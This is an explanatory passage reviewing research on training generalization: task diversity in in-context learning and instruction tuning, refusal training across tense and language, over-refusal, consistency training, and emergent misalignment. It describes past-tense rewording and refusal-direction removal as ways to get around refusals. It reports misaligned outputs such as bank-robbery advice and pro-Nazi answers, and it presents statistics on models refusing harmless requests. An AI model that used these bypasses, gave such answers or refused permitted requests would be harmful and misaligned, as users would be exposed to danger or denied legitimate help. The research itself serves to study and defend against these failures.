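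On this account, the number of tasks matters only indirectly. The degree-three term depends on the mean and covariance of the training tasks. The higher terms that lead to memorizing depend on finer statistics, such as skewness (lopsidedness) and kurtosis (how heavy the tails are). In a normal distribution, the mean and covariance determine these finer statistics, but any finite sample of tasks deviates from those values by chance. The deviations are roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks leave about half as much to memorize.

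If that is right, a few well-chosen tasks should be enough. In one three-dimensional experiment, the researchers chose four tasks with a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction, which puts them at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A model with fixed features trained on them generalized almost perfectly and had not begun to memorize after more than 800 million prompts.

They also trained transformers, which can learn features, on three sets of 256 eight-dimensional tasks with the same mean and covariance. The transformer trained on an ordinary random set approached ridge regression and then began to memorize. The other two sets had no skewness. Memorization began later with the set that had reduced kurtosis, and the transformer kept generalizing throughout training with the set that had almost none. Comparing these two sets gives better evidence about kurtosis, because the ordinary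 set also differs from them in skewness.

This is strong evidence that the task count isn't the cause. The count is still useful, because a developer who draws tasks at random can reduce these accidental patterns only by drawing more. Choosing the tasks deliberately instead requires knowing the distribution they should represent.

Turnbull and Simon show that a model can generalize in this way without learning features, but not that transformers do. They also varied the number of training tasks for a fixed-feature model, and its performance on new tasks kept improving up to about 64 training tasks. But they stopped those runs once the model came close to the best degree-three solution, so that experiment can't show how long the improvement would have lasted.

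Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, reach a compatible result with a single-layer transformer simplified until its whole course of training can be calculated. It too only reweights fixed quantities computed from the prompt. With 10 training prompts, the training error fell almost to zero while the error on new tasks rose. With 100, both errors fell. But each prompt has its own task, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of tasks from that of the amount of data. This model also memorizes by fitting its few training prompts exactly, whereas the memorizing predictor picks the most likely task from a list.

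### From regression to conduct

The values of these thresholds don't carry over to language models. They range from four chosen tasks to more than 16,000 random ones, depending on the model and how the researchers picked the tasks. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks or measure their diversity, and text has no obvious equivalent of the angle between two tasks. Finding out whether instruction following has its own threshold requires experiments on instruction tuning.

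Learning ridge regression also differs from learning a rule against harm, because ridge regression fits whatever examples are in the prompt, while the rule should hold even when those examples show someone breaking it. A model that is excellent at inferring new tasks from context could, for that reason, follow bad examples as readily as good ones.

The largest difference between regression and conduct is in which solution is simpler. In regression, the narrow solution is more complicated because it has to store a list of tasks, so a preference for simple solutions favors the general method. With conduct, the narrow rule may be as simple as the broad one, or simpler. "Refuse harm in chat," for example, doesn't require a list of chats. If both rules fit the training data equally well, the loss advantage in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula is zero, so more training has no effect and complexity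 alone determines which rule the formula favors. As in the earlier calculation with two rules, only tasks outside chat would change that. This applies the formula beyond the problems on which Wurgaft and colleagues tested it.

The regression results are a better guide to testing. On new tasks inside the cap, a specialist can match or beat a generalist, which is one more reason to test safety rules out of distribution. Developers should repeat such tests during training, because a model that handles unfamiliar settings well may later get worse at them while its training loss continues to fall.

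## Instruction tuning: many instructions or many examples of each

A pretrained language model is trained to continue text, so it may respond to a question by writing another question. Developers correct this with *instruction tuning*, which is supervised fine-tuning on examples that pair an instruction, such as "Translate this sentence into French", with a suitable response. No training set can include every instruction users will think of, so a useful model also has to follow instructions it has never seen. In the regression experiments, a general method appeared only above a certain number of tasks. A developer with a fixed number of examples has to choose between many instructions with few examples each and few instructions with many examples each.

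Early studies favored training on more instructions. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, rewrote 62 language datasets as instructions and grouped them by type, such as translation or sentiment analysis. They tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on some types and tested it on others. The average score on three unseen types rose with nearly every type they added to training, from one up to seven, and showed no sign of leveling off. Tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen types, possibly because the training tasks used up their capacity.

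*Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022) varied the number of training tasks, up to 757, separately from the number of examples per task. Scores on unseen types of task rose by about the same amount each time the number of tasks doubled, but using more than 64 examples per task did not raise them further. A model trained on 757 tasks almost matched a larger model trained on 128 tasks.

### One rule, one instruction

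Real tasks differ in difficulty, length and overlap with pretraining, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of their number. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, used an artificial task instead. Each instruction is a rule for rewriting a string of letters, and the model has to replace the leftmost match:

| Rule | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
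| iss → art | mississippi | martissippi |

The sequence "iss" occurs twice in "mississippi", and only the first occurrence changes.

The researchers trained small networks from scratch, so pretraining couldn't help. Every training set had a million examples, divided equally among the rules. The test used 100,000 examples with new rules.

| Rules in training | Examples per rule | Result on new rules |
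|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 300 | more than 3,300 | never generalizes |
| About 400 | about 2,500 | accuracy jumps |
| 1,000 or more | 1,000 or fewer | always generalizes |

Above 1,000 rules, a handful of examples per rule was enough. Below 300, thousands of examples per rule didn't help.

In a second version of the task, some rules didn't apply to their inputs. The rule above, for example, leaves "canada" unchanged because the word doesn't contain "iss". Such cases made up 10% to 50% of the training data. Models trained on fewer than about 400 rules copied every input unchanged, while models trained on more rules learned to make the replacement when the rule applied and leave the input unchanged when it didn't. The share of cases without a match made little difference.

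Copying is an attractive proxy because it is correct more often than any single rule's replacement. With 100,000 examples and 100 rules, if 10% of the examples have no match, copying is correct 10,000 times and each rule's replacement only 900 times. The copying models would have scored perfectly on a test with only no-match cases.

With 10,000 rules or more, models generalized even when a few rules supplied most of the examples, but with 1,000 rules, accuracy fell steeply once the examples were spread too unevenly among them. Zhang and colleagues explain that most of the rules then appeared so rarely that the model was in effect learning from fewer than 500.

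### Different rules and different strings

The rules had to be varied as well as numerous. The researchers also trained models on rules that used only patterned strings, such as repeated letters (aaabbbccc), repeated sequences (abcabc) or mirrored ones (abccbaabc). A model trained on one kind could handle new rules with the same degree of repetition, but its accuracy on less repetitive rules was zero. Combining repeated letters with repeated sequences didn't help. Models trained on all three kinds generalized to less repetitive rules and to unpatterned ones if they saw enough rules. In the expanded version of the work, *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), 500 rules were too few and 5,000 gave high accuracy. The regression models trained on a narrow cap had a similar problem.

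Variety in the input strings reduced the number of rules needed. When the sequence to be replaced occurred exactly once in every training string, a model trained on 1,000 rules got 41% right on strings where the sequence occurred between 1 and 20 times. Accuracy was 94% when the training set included strings with 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 occurrences. The same change raised accuracy from 0% to 62% with 500 rules, but accuracy stayed at 0% with 200.

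One likely reason is that "replace the first match" and "replace every match" give the same result on strings with a single occurrence. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained on 1,000 rules and only strings with 20 occurrences did even worse, at 28%.

The pattern also appeared in a pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 40,000 examples of a harder task. The model had to replace a word in a sentence and encrypt the replacement by shifting its letters along the alphabet. When the training data included few rules, it handled only the sentences where the rule didn't apply.

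### Spreading the budget in real models

For a practical test, the researchers fine-tuned two code models on 20,000 examples, replacing some of the coding examples with ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They averaged the results on two coding tests and their extended versions.

| General examples out of 20,000 | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | CodeQwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.2% | 65.4% |
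| 1,000 | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| 2,000 | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| 3,000 | 66.2% | 67.9% |
| 4,000 | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| 5,000 | 64.5% | 66.9% |

A little general data helped both models, but DeepSeek-Coder lost most of the gain with 5,000 general examples. With 2,000, its score on HumanEval rose from 62.2% to 68.3%, or about ten more of the 164 problems, while its score on the other test slipped from 75.7% to 75.4%. The best mix of 20,000 examples beat 75,000 coding examples, which scored 66.4%, although the larger run apparently used a different fine-tuning method.

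*ONLY-IF* (2024), the latest version of the work, adds general-purpose models. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on UltraInteract, a collection of math, coding and logic problems, and replaced part of it with examples from Alpaca or OpenOrca, both broad collections.

| Training data | Instruction following | Average of the other tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 UltraInteract | 25.3 | 47.3 |
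| 10,000 UltraInteract, 10,000 OpenOrca | 43.9 | 49.0 |
| 10,000 UltraInteract, 10,000 Alpaca | 36.4 | 51.5 |
| 80,000 UltraInteract | 24.7 | 51.6 |

Quadrupling the UltraInteract data improved the other tests but not instruction following. Replacing half of the smaller set with other data improved both, but the gains outside instruction following were less consistent. Using Alpaca for a third of 60,000 examples lowered the average on the other tests from 50.4 to 47.9. Each replacement also changed the source and style of the answers, so variety may not explain all of the gains.

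### When better or repeated examples win

Several studies of newer models find that variety helps little or even hurts performance. Most of them concern reasoning, which developers teach by training a model to imitate long worked solutions. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, tested the tradeoff directly by training Qwen2.5-32B on 50 solutions to math problems. The model got 21.2% of competition problems right when trained on five solutions to each of ten problems, and 19.3% when trained on one solution to each of 50 problems.

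The difficulty of the training problems also made little difference, but the source of the solutions mattered a lot. Fifty solutions written by experienced human problem solvers produced accuracies of only 4% to 6%, even after several rounds of revision. The researchers suspect that variety was part of the reason, because several people had written the solutions in different styles.

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo3-7B for 51,200 updates in each run. The model averaged 17% on three reasoning tests after one pass through 51,200 examples, and 38% after 128 passes through 400 examples. Part of the gap arose because models trained in a single pass finished only 24% of their answers, compared with about 89% for models trained for 32 passes.

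Repetition helped only up to a point. Qwen3-4B did best with eight passes through 6,400 examples, scoring 29%, and fell to 12% with 128 passes through 400. The small sets were random samples from a mixture of math, coding, instruction following and conversation, so they probably kept much of its variety.

Quality can outweigh coverage too. For *OpenThoughts* (2025), Guha, Marten and colleagues ran over 1,000 experiments on how to build a reasoning dataset. With 31,600 examples, training on coding questions from the two best sources gave an average score of 41.3% across math, code and science, compared with 36.4% for sixteen sources. But they added sources in order of quality, so the larger mix contained worse questions as well as more varied ones. The experiment therefore can't show how variety affects scores when quality is equal.

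Guha and colleagues also found that keeping the hardest questions worked best for code, but difficulty had only a small effect in Du and colleagues' experiments. According to *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), difficult examples are not reliably useful. Its method selects examples that help a model when they appear in its prompt. Training on 10% of the data, selected this way, matched or beat training on the full set, and the method worked best when the selection also had to be diverse. In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) looked for simple predictors of an example's usefulness and found that the response's share of the example's text predicted it better than the usual alternatives.

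Other evidence favors variety even for reasoning. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images and text, reports gains from more varied answers to the same questions and from data in several domains. Strict filtering reduced performance by removing some of that variety. Short training runs could also make a dataset look worse than it is. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), performance on other kinds of task first fell during fine-tuning, then recovered and passed its starting level.

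The studies disagree partly because they define variety differently. Fifty competition problems are fifty examples of roughly one instruction, "solve this problem and give the answer". Cutting them to ten keeps that instruction in training, and the test uses it again. Zhang and colleagues' rewriting experiments tested new instructions, and extra examples of the training instructions didn't help.

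General instructions improved the code models on coding tests, but a wider range of coding questions made Guha and colleagues' models worse. Neither result gives developers a fixed rule for how much quality to trade for variety.

The range of instructions still matters on tests of instruction following itself. *VerIF* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on five types of constraint, such as length and required keywords. The models also improved on most untrained types, though by less. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) tested models on new constraints and found that most models had overfitted to a small set of familiar constraints.

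### What stays the same when the instruction changes

Training on many tasks teaches a model to follow instructions only if it shows the model that the instruction determines the answer. When Wei and colleagues trained copies of their model on the same datasets without the instructions, the copies did much worse on unseen types of task.

A model can also become tied to one form of instruction. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, models trained only on written definitions of tasks did poorly when the test gave examples instead, and vice versa. A model trained on both did well with either.

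Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, show what happens when the instruction never varies. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, always with the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". The model solved 98% of ordinary puzzles but none in which the prompt renamed the moves, for example by using 1 for up. When the researchers kept a renamed prompt but made the game accept only the original words, the model solved 93%, which shows that it could still play but was ignoring the instructions. Every training prompt had used the same names, so training never penalized the model for ignoring them.

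The researchers next gave the moves new random names in each training example and stated the names in the prompt. The model solved 84% to 92% of puzzles with unfamiliar names and 91% of ordinary ones. When the prompt gave new names but the game accepted only the original words, the model solved none. The researchers used these tests to choose which saved version of each model to report, which may have inflated the scores but is unlikely to explain a rise from zero to over 80%.

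If p is a prompt, f(p) the model's answer and g a renaming of the moves, the first model behaved as if f(g(p)) = f(p). It was invariant to the instruction, when it should have responded to it. The second model came close to f(g(p)) = g(f(p)), a property called *equivariance*. Renaming the moves in the prompt renamed them in the answer, so the relation between instruction and answer stayed the same.

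Varying the names didn't make the model better at the puzzle itself. On larger grids with two boxes, its success rate fell from 19% to 9%, and it reached 40% only when the demonstrations also included written reasoning. The new skill also had limits. In a card game where the goal is to make 24 by arithmetic, similar training taught Llama-3.1-8B to follow new values for the face cards, and it succeeded 64% of the time when they were worth 5 and 72% when they were worth 7. When the prompt set them to 12, higher than any value used in training, it succeeded 10% of the time.

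Learning to follow instructions also doesn't teach a model which ones to decline. In the string experiments, the model left its input unchanged only when the input contained nothing for the rule to change, never because following the rule would have been wrong.

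## Refusals across tense, language and format

Developers teach a model which instructions to decline mainly by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals. They often also reward refusals through reinforcement learning. Companies rarely publish this data, but Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, released a small set that other researchers have reused. It contains 2,000 harmful questions that GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote as instructions, along with that model's answers, most of which are refusals.

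The requests in this set differ in topic but hardly in form. They are short, direct instructions in English, and most of the answers combine a stock apology with an explanation. None involves tools, which lowered refusal rates in all eight models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested. The data therefore fits both "refuse harm" and "refuse harmful instructions in plain English".

Bianchi and colleagues found that a model trained on the original questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the questions rewritten as instructions or on an equal mix of both. Models could also reject a hateful claim when asked for their opinion, then argue for it when instructed to.

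According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI trained o3 to refuse, but trained the newer GPT-5 Thinking with a safety method that focuses on whether the answer is safe.

### A change of tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) rewrote 100 harmful requests in the past tense, with 20 attempts per request. They counted refusal as having failed on a request if any attempt drew an unsafe answer. They then repeated the test with the future tense.

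| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

Repeated attempts raise these figures, but GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 57% of the requests on the first past-tense attempt. The table uses GPT-4's verdicts, and with Llama-3 70B as the judge, the rates fall to 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude.

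R2D2 did worst despite extra training against a different way of getting around refusals. Reasoning before answering didn't solve the problem either. When o1 failed to refuse, summaries of its reasoning showed that it recognized the request might be harmful but often answered because the question was about the past. Many of its answers were less specific than those of other models.

Every model refused harmful requests more often when they were phrased in the future tense than in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest two possible reasons. The training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or models may treat questions about history as less harmful. If the second explanation is right, tense is a partly legitimate clue, since many questions about past crimes are harmless. But judges rated the answers as unsafe, so the models relied on that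 clue too much. The experiments don't show which of the two is right.

Tense is probably one of several changes in linguistic form that can weaken refusals. *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize* (Long, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety fine-tuning on one linguistic form fails to carry over even to minimal variations. *Mood Matters* (2026) tests more broadly, using seven grammatical versions of each of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that resemble them.

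### Adding past-tense refusals

Andriushchenko and Flammarion next fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 refusals of past-tense requests, keeping that number fixed while varying how many ordinary conversations were in the training data. The table gives approximate conversation counts, calculated from the percentages.

| Share of past-tense refusals | Ordinary conversations | Unsafe answers in the past tense | Harmless requests refused |
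|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

The training refusals covered 50 harmful requests and the test used 50 others, so about eight past-tense versions of each training request were enough to change how the model treated new requests. These versions distinguish "refuse harm in the present tense" from "refuse harm in any tense", because only the second rule calls for refusing them.

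But the same examples also fit the rule "refuse anything on a sensitive topic". The harmless test requests covered the same topics as the harmful ones, and the model refused more of them as the share of ordinary conversations fell. The 2% mixture gave the best balance. It gave unsafe answers to 24% of past-tense requests, compared with 27% for Llama-3 8B, and refused 6% of harmless requests, compared with 19%.

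### The same requests in other languages

Earlier studies found that refusal training in English carries over to other languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest this happens because models represent a sentence and its translation similarly, whereas different tenses need distinct representations.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* that refusals carry over across languages, but unevenly. They translated 572 harmful English requests into 13 languages and measured how often three models complied. The table shows the results for English and five other languages.

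| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

More recent models can be much more consistent. In July 2026, *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compared safety scores on English prompts with scores on the full set, which covers four languages including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both. The other twelve models scored an average of 0.03 lower on the full set. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53. English prompts make up a quarter of the full set, so Gemini's average in the other three languages was about 0.49.

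Four languages are too few to show how models handle less widely supported ones. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested models in South Asian languages and found that responses to the same prompt received the same safety judgment in every language only 12.8% of the time. This measure is strict because a different judgment in just one language counts as disagreement.

### One direction for refusal

Despite these differences, the models seem to use much the same internal mechanism to refuse in each language. As a model reads a prompt, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. Wang and colleagues computed the average activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and subtracted one average from the other:

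r = average(harmful) − average(harmless).

The result, r, is a candidate for the *refusal direction*. The researchers computed a candidate at each of several points in the network and chose the one whose removal reduced refusals the most.

They then removed the English direction from the activations while the models answered in other languages. Compliance with harmful requests rose sharply in all of them. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts also worked, bringing compliance close to 90% or above in every other language where the model normally refused. Adding the English direction had the opposite effect, reducing Gemma's compliance to 0% in most languages, although in Yoruba it fell only from 58% to 28%.

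Wang and colleagues claim universality only for *safety-aligned* languages, meaning those in which a model already refuses reliably. For those languages the evidence is strong, because changing the direction changed the behavior. A shared mechanism may also extend beyond safety. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals of harmful requests with refusals to answer for lack of knowledge, and describes both as a shared commitment to refuse that the model later makes specific.

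### A shared mechanism with uneven recognition

A model can use the same refusal mechanism in every language and still refuse unevenly if it recognizes harm better in some languages than in others. Suppose the model gives each prompt a harm score and refuses when the score is above a threshold. Harmless prompts average 0 in both English and a second language, while harmful ones average 3 in English and 2 in the second language. The standard deviation is 1 in each case.

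| Language | Threshold | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.5 | 93% | 7% |
| Other language | 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Other language | 0.5 | 93% | 31% |

The refusal rule is the same in the first two rows, but its input signal is weaker in the second language. Erasing the score would stop refusals in both languages, much as removing the refusal direction did. Lowering the threshold raises refusals of harmful requests in the second language to the English level, but also makes the model refuse 31% of harmless ones. Better recognition of harm would avoid this side effect.

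Wang and colleagues found signs that models recognize harmful prompts less well in languages other than English. They measured how clearly the activations for harmful and harmless prompts formed separate clusters, using a score with a maximum of 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 in English but 0.22 in German, 0.24 in Thai and 0.23 in Chinese. Harmful prompts that the models answered lay between the two clusters. When the researchers shifted the activations of these prompts toward those of refused prompts, the models refused nearly all of them.

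The clustering score doesn't explain the differences among the other languages. Llama complied with fewer harmful requests in German than in Thai (3.5% against 10.0%), although its German score was slightly lower. Yoruba had a higher score (0.32) than either, yet Llama complied with most harmful requests in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute this to harmful Yoruba prompts forming a compact cluster that was poorly separated from the harmless one. They measured activations at the layer where refusal arises, presumably after the model has recognized the harm, so they didn't observe the recognition.

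### Harmless training in nine languages

Refusals can also become uneven after release, when someone fine-tunes the model for another purpose. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six small models on 1,000 harmless examples, using versions of the same data in nine languages. They then tested each model on 440 harmful prompts in English and in the language of fine-tuning. These are the rates of compliance before and after fine-tuning in Hindi:

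| Model | English prompts | Hindi prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

Training on harmless Hindi data weakened Llama's refusals in English and strengthened them in Hindi. Qwen complied with fewer harmful requests, but this may not be an improvement in safety, because it also complied with fewer harmless ones. In a larger, 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, fine-tuning in English barely changed the English results, but fine-tuning in Portuguese made the model comply with four times as many harmful prompts in Portuguese. A developer who trained and tested only in English would have missed the increase.

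The changes inside the models were also hard to predict. In five of the six models, fine-tuning in English moved the internal boundary between harmful and harmless English prompts the most, but often changed the compliance rate the least. The main experiments used fairly aggressive training settings, but gentler settings also changed refusal rates substantially in the models tested. All the models in the main experiments had at most 4 billion parameters, and the larger ones changed less.

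### Refusing harmless requests

Training can also make refusals too broad. Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned versions of LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 of their safety examples. Adding 500 to 1,000 was enough to make the model much less harmful, with no clear loss of general ability. With 2,000, about 9% of the data, the model was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo.

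*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces such errors to pretraining, which leaves harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes with similar internal representations. Training a model to refuse one kind therefore also affects the other, so earlier training influences how far a refusal spreads. In the paper, training the model to separate the two kinds reduced over-refusal while preserving safety.

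The wording of the refusals also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each refusal in Bianchi and colleagues' data into a stock sentence, such as "I can't help with that", and the reason after it. They fine-tuned models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the form of the refusals. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's results on two tests with harmful requests and two with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

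| Form of the refusals in training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence and reason | 2% and 2% | 39% and 41% |
| Stock sentence only | 3% and 2% | 48% and 44% |
| One of 15 varied sentences, and reason | 2% and 2% | 55% and 55% |
| Reason only | 2% and 6% | 71% and 60% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 4% and 5% | 80% and 72% |

A likely explanation is that the model can learn to produce a stock sentence without processing the request closely. It can predict the opening "I'm sorry" from one alarming word, but to explain why forging money is illegal, it must identify what the user wants to do. Even a fixed "Thank you for asking!" before each reason made over-refusal worse, though it isn't a refusal. Varying the sentence helped somewhat, but fifteen different sentences still did worse than none. Larger sets of safety examples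 showed the same trend.

Kim and Kim also tested whether the model associates the stock sentence with particular words. They added the sentence only to refusals of requests containing a chosen word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the shares for the other words mostly changed little. When the word was "money", the share of harmless "money" questions answered fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when any of the other four words was chosen, so most of the drop was not specific to choosing "money".

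Without the stock sentence, Llama answered slightly more of the harmful requests on one of the two tests. But on four harder sets of prompts, designed partly to get around refusals, it did about as well as with the sentence.

### Near-miss pairs

A *near-miss pair* is a harmful request and a harmless one that look alike but call for different responses. For example, "How do I kill the weeds in my garden?" is harmless, but the same question about a neighbor is not. A model that refuses every request containing "kill" will wrongly refuse the first question, while one that ignores both the word and its object may answer the second. To handle both correctly, a rule must use what differs between the questions, which here is the object of "kill".

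A helpful answer to the question about weeds separates "refuse harm" from "refuse anything containing the word kill", because only "refuse harm" predicts it. Refusing the harmful question doesn't separate them, because both rules predict a refusal.

Translations and past-tense versions of harmful requests show the model which changes should leave a refusal in place, while near-miss pairs show it which changes should end one. Training that includes only new forms of harmful requests can make the model refuse more broadly without teaching it when not to refuse, which may be why wrong refusals rose so quickly in the past-tense experiment.

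*Safety for Whom?* (2026) tests such pairs. Both requests in a pair mention the same event or institution, but the harmless one asks for a factual explanation and the harmful one for advocacy or persuasion. Adding these pairs to the training data sharply reduced wrong refusals near the boundary, while the refusal rate for harmful requests stayed high.

### Training for consistency

*Consistency training* teaches a model to respond to an altered prompt as it already responds to the original. If the alteration should make no difference, this turns the formula for invariance, f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), into a training objective. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions. (Sycophancy means agreeing with users even when they are wrong, and a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around refusals.)

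The first version works on the model's answers:

1. The model answers a harmful request in its plain form.
2. The researchers surround the request with text designed to get around refusals, and the model answers again.
3. They keep the cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the altered one, between 830 and 1,330 examples per model.
4. They fine-tune the model to give its original refusal in response to the altered prompt.

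The second version minimizes the squared distance between activations, ‖h(altered) − h₀(plain)‖², averaged over the layers and over the tokens that both prompts share at the end. Here h is the activation in the model being trained, and h₀ is the activation in the model before training.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Before | Trained on answers | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
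| Unsafe answers, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Training on answers prevented far more unsafe responses, including to some kinds of altered prompt not seen in training, but it also caused more wrong refusals. The two sets of harmless test prompts are small (86 and 105), but the drop in prompts answered on WildJailbreak is too large to be noise. The training examples were all refusals, and Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones would fix the problem.

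Much of the benefit may come from including altered prompts in training, whatever the source of the answers. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemini on refusals written by its predecessor, unsafe answers fell to 11.2% and 13.9% on the two tests, and the model answered 87.5% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Consistency training has the advantage of using the model's own answers as targets, so developers don't have to rewrite them whenever their guidelines change.

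The method also assumes that the model behaves well on the plain prompt. Irpan and colleagues removed cases where it didn't, because otherwise training could make the model consistently unsafe. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes such an effect in already sycophantic models, which became more sycophantic.

A model can also learn to ignore useful information. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four kinds of consistency training on two small models. The tests used multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a user's guess at the answer, and did not involve refusals. All four methods made the models follow wrong hints less often, but they reduced the influence of correct hints by about as much. This is unsurprising, since a model can satisfy each of the training objectives by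 ignoring the hint.

The improvement also depended on where the hint appeared. Every training example placed it before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt instead, the activation-based method reduced the models' tendency to follow wrong hints by less than a tenth. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes a method that uses reinforcement learning to make a model choose the hinted answer about as often with the hint as without it. But in Llama-3.1-8B, this method's effect depended much less on the hint's position.

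Gupta, Zhang and Jin also tried to teach the models to distinguish good hints from bad ones by changing the target answers according to whether the hint was correct. This mostly weakened the models' resistance to wrong hints without making them selective.

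## Insecure code and health advice: narrow training that spreads

Refusal training in English chat often failed to carry over to a new tense or an unfamiliar language, but other behaviors spread much further than their training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests paired with insecure code, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this *emergent misalignment*, and *Nature* published a version of the work in January 2026.

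The training data contains 6,000 requests for help with Python. The assistant always writes code with a security hole that the user didn't ask for, and gives no warning. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that models trained on this data praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

Betley and colleagues also trained two control models. One learned from secure answers to the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure answers, but the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned, so insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause the effect. The researchers suggested that a legitimate request explains the code without implying that the assistant is malicious.

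When Dubiński and colleagues later repeated the second control with GPT-4.1, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But when they surrounded the questions with text resembling the training requests, including a note about "legitimate purposes", 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions per domain. Training on wrong answers in any one domain caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Models without refusal training also became misaligned, so a loss of refusals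 can't be the whole explanation.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, without the many clues that example answers contain about whoever wrote them, so the model is unlikely to have simply copied a misaligned author. Rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks can have similar effects.

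### A character the model already represents

The *persona account* explains this spread by what the model learned in pretraining. The pretraining text contains the words of many kinds of people, including criminals and fictional villains, and the model learns to imitate them all. Fine-tuning on bad answers makes the model more likely to imitate the characters who would write such answers. Those characters also behave badly in other domains, so the model does too.

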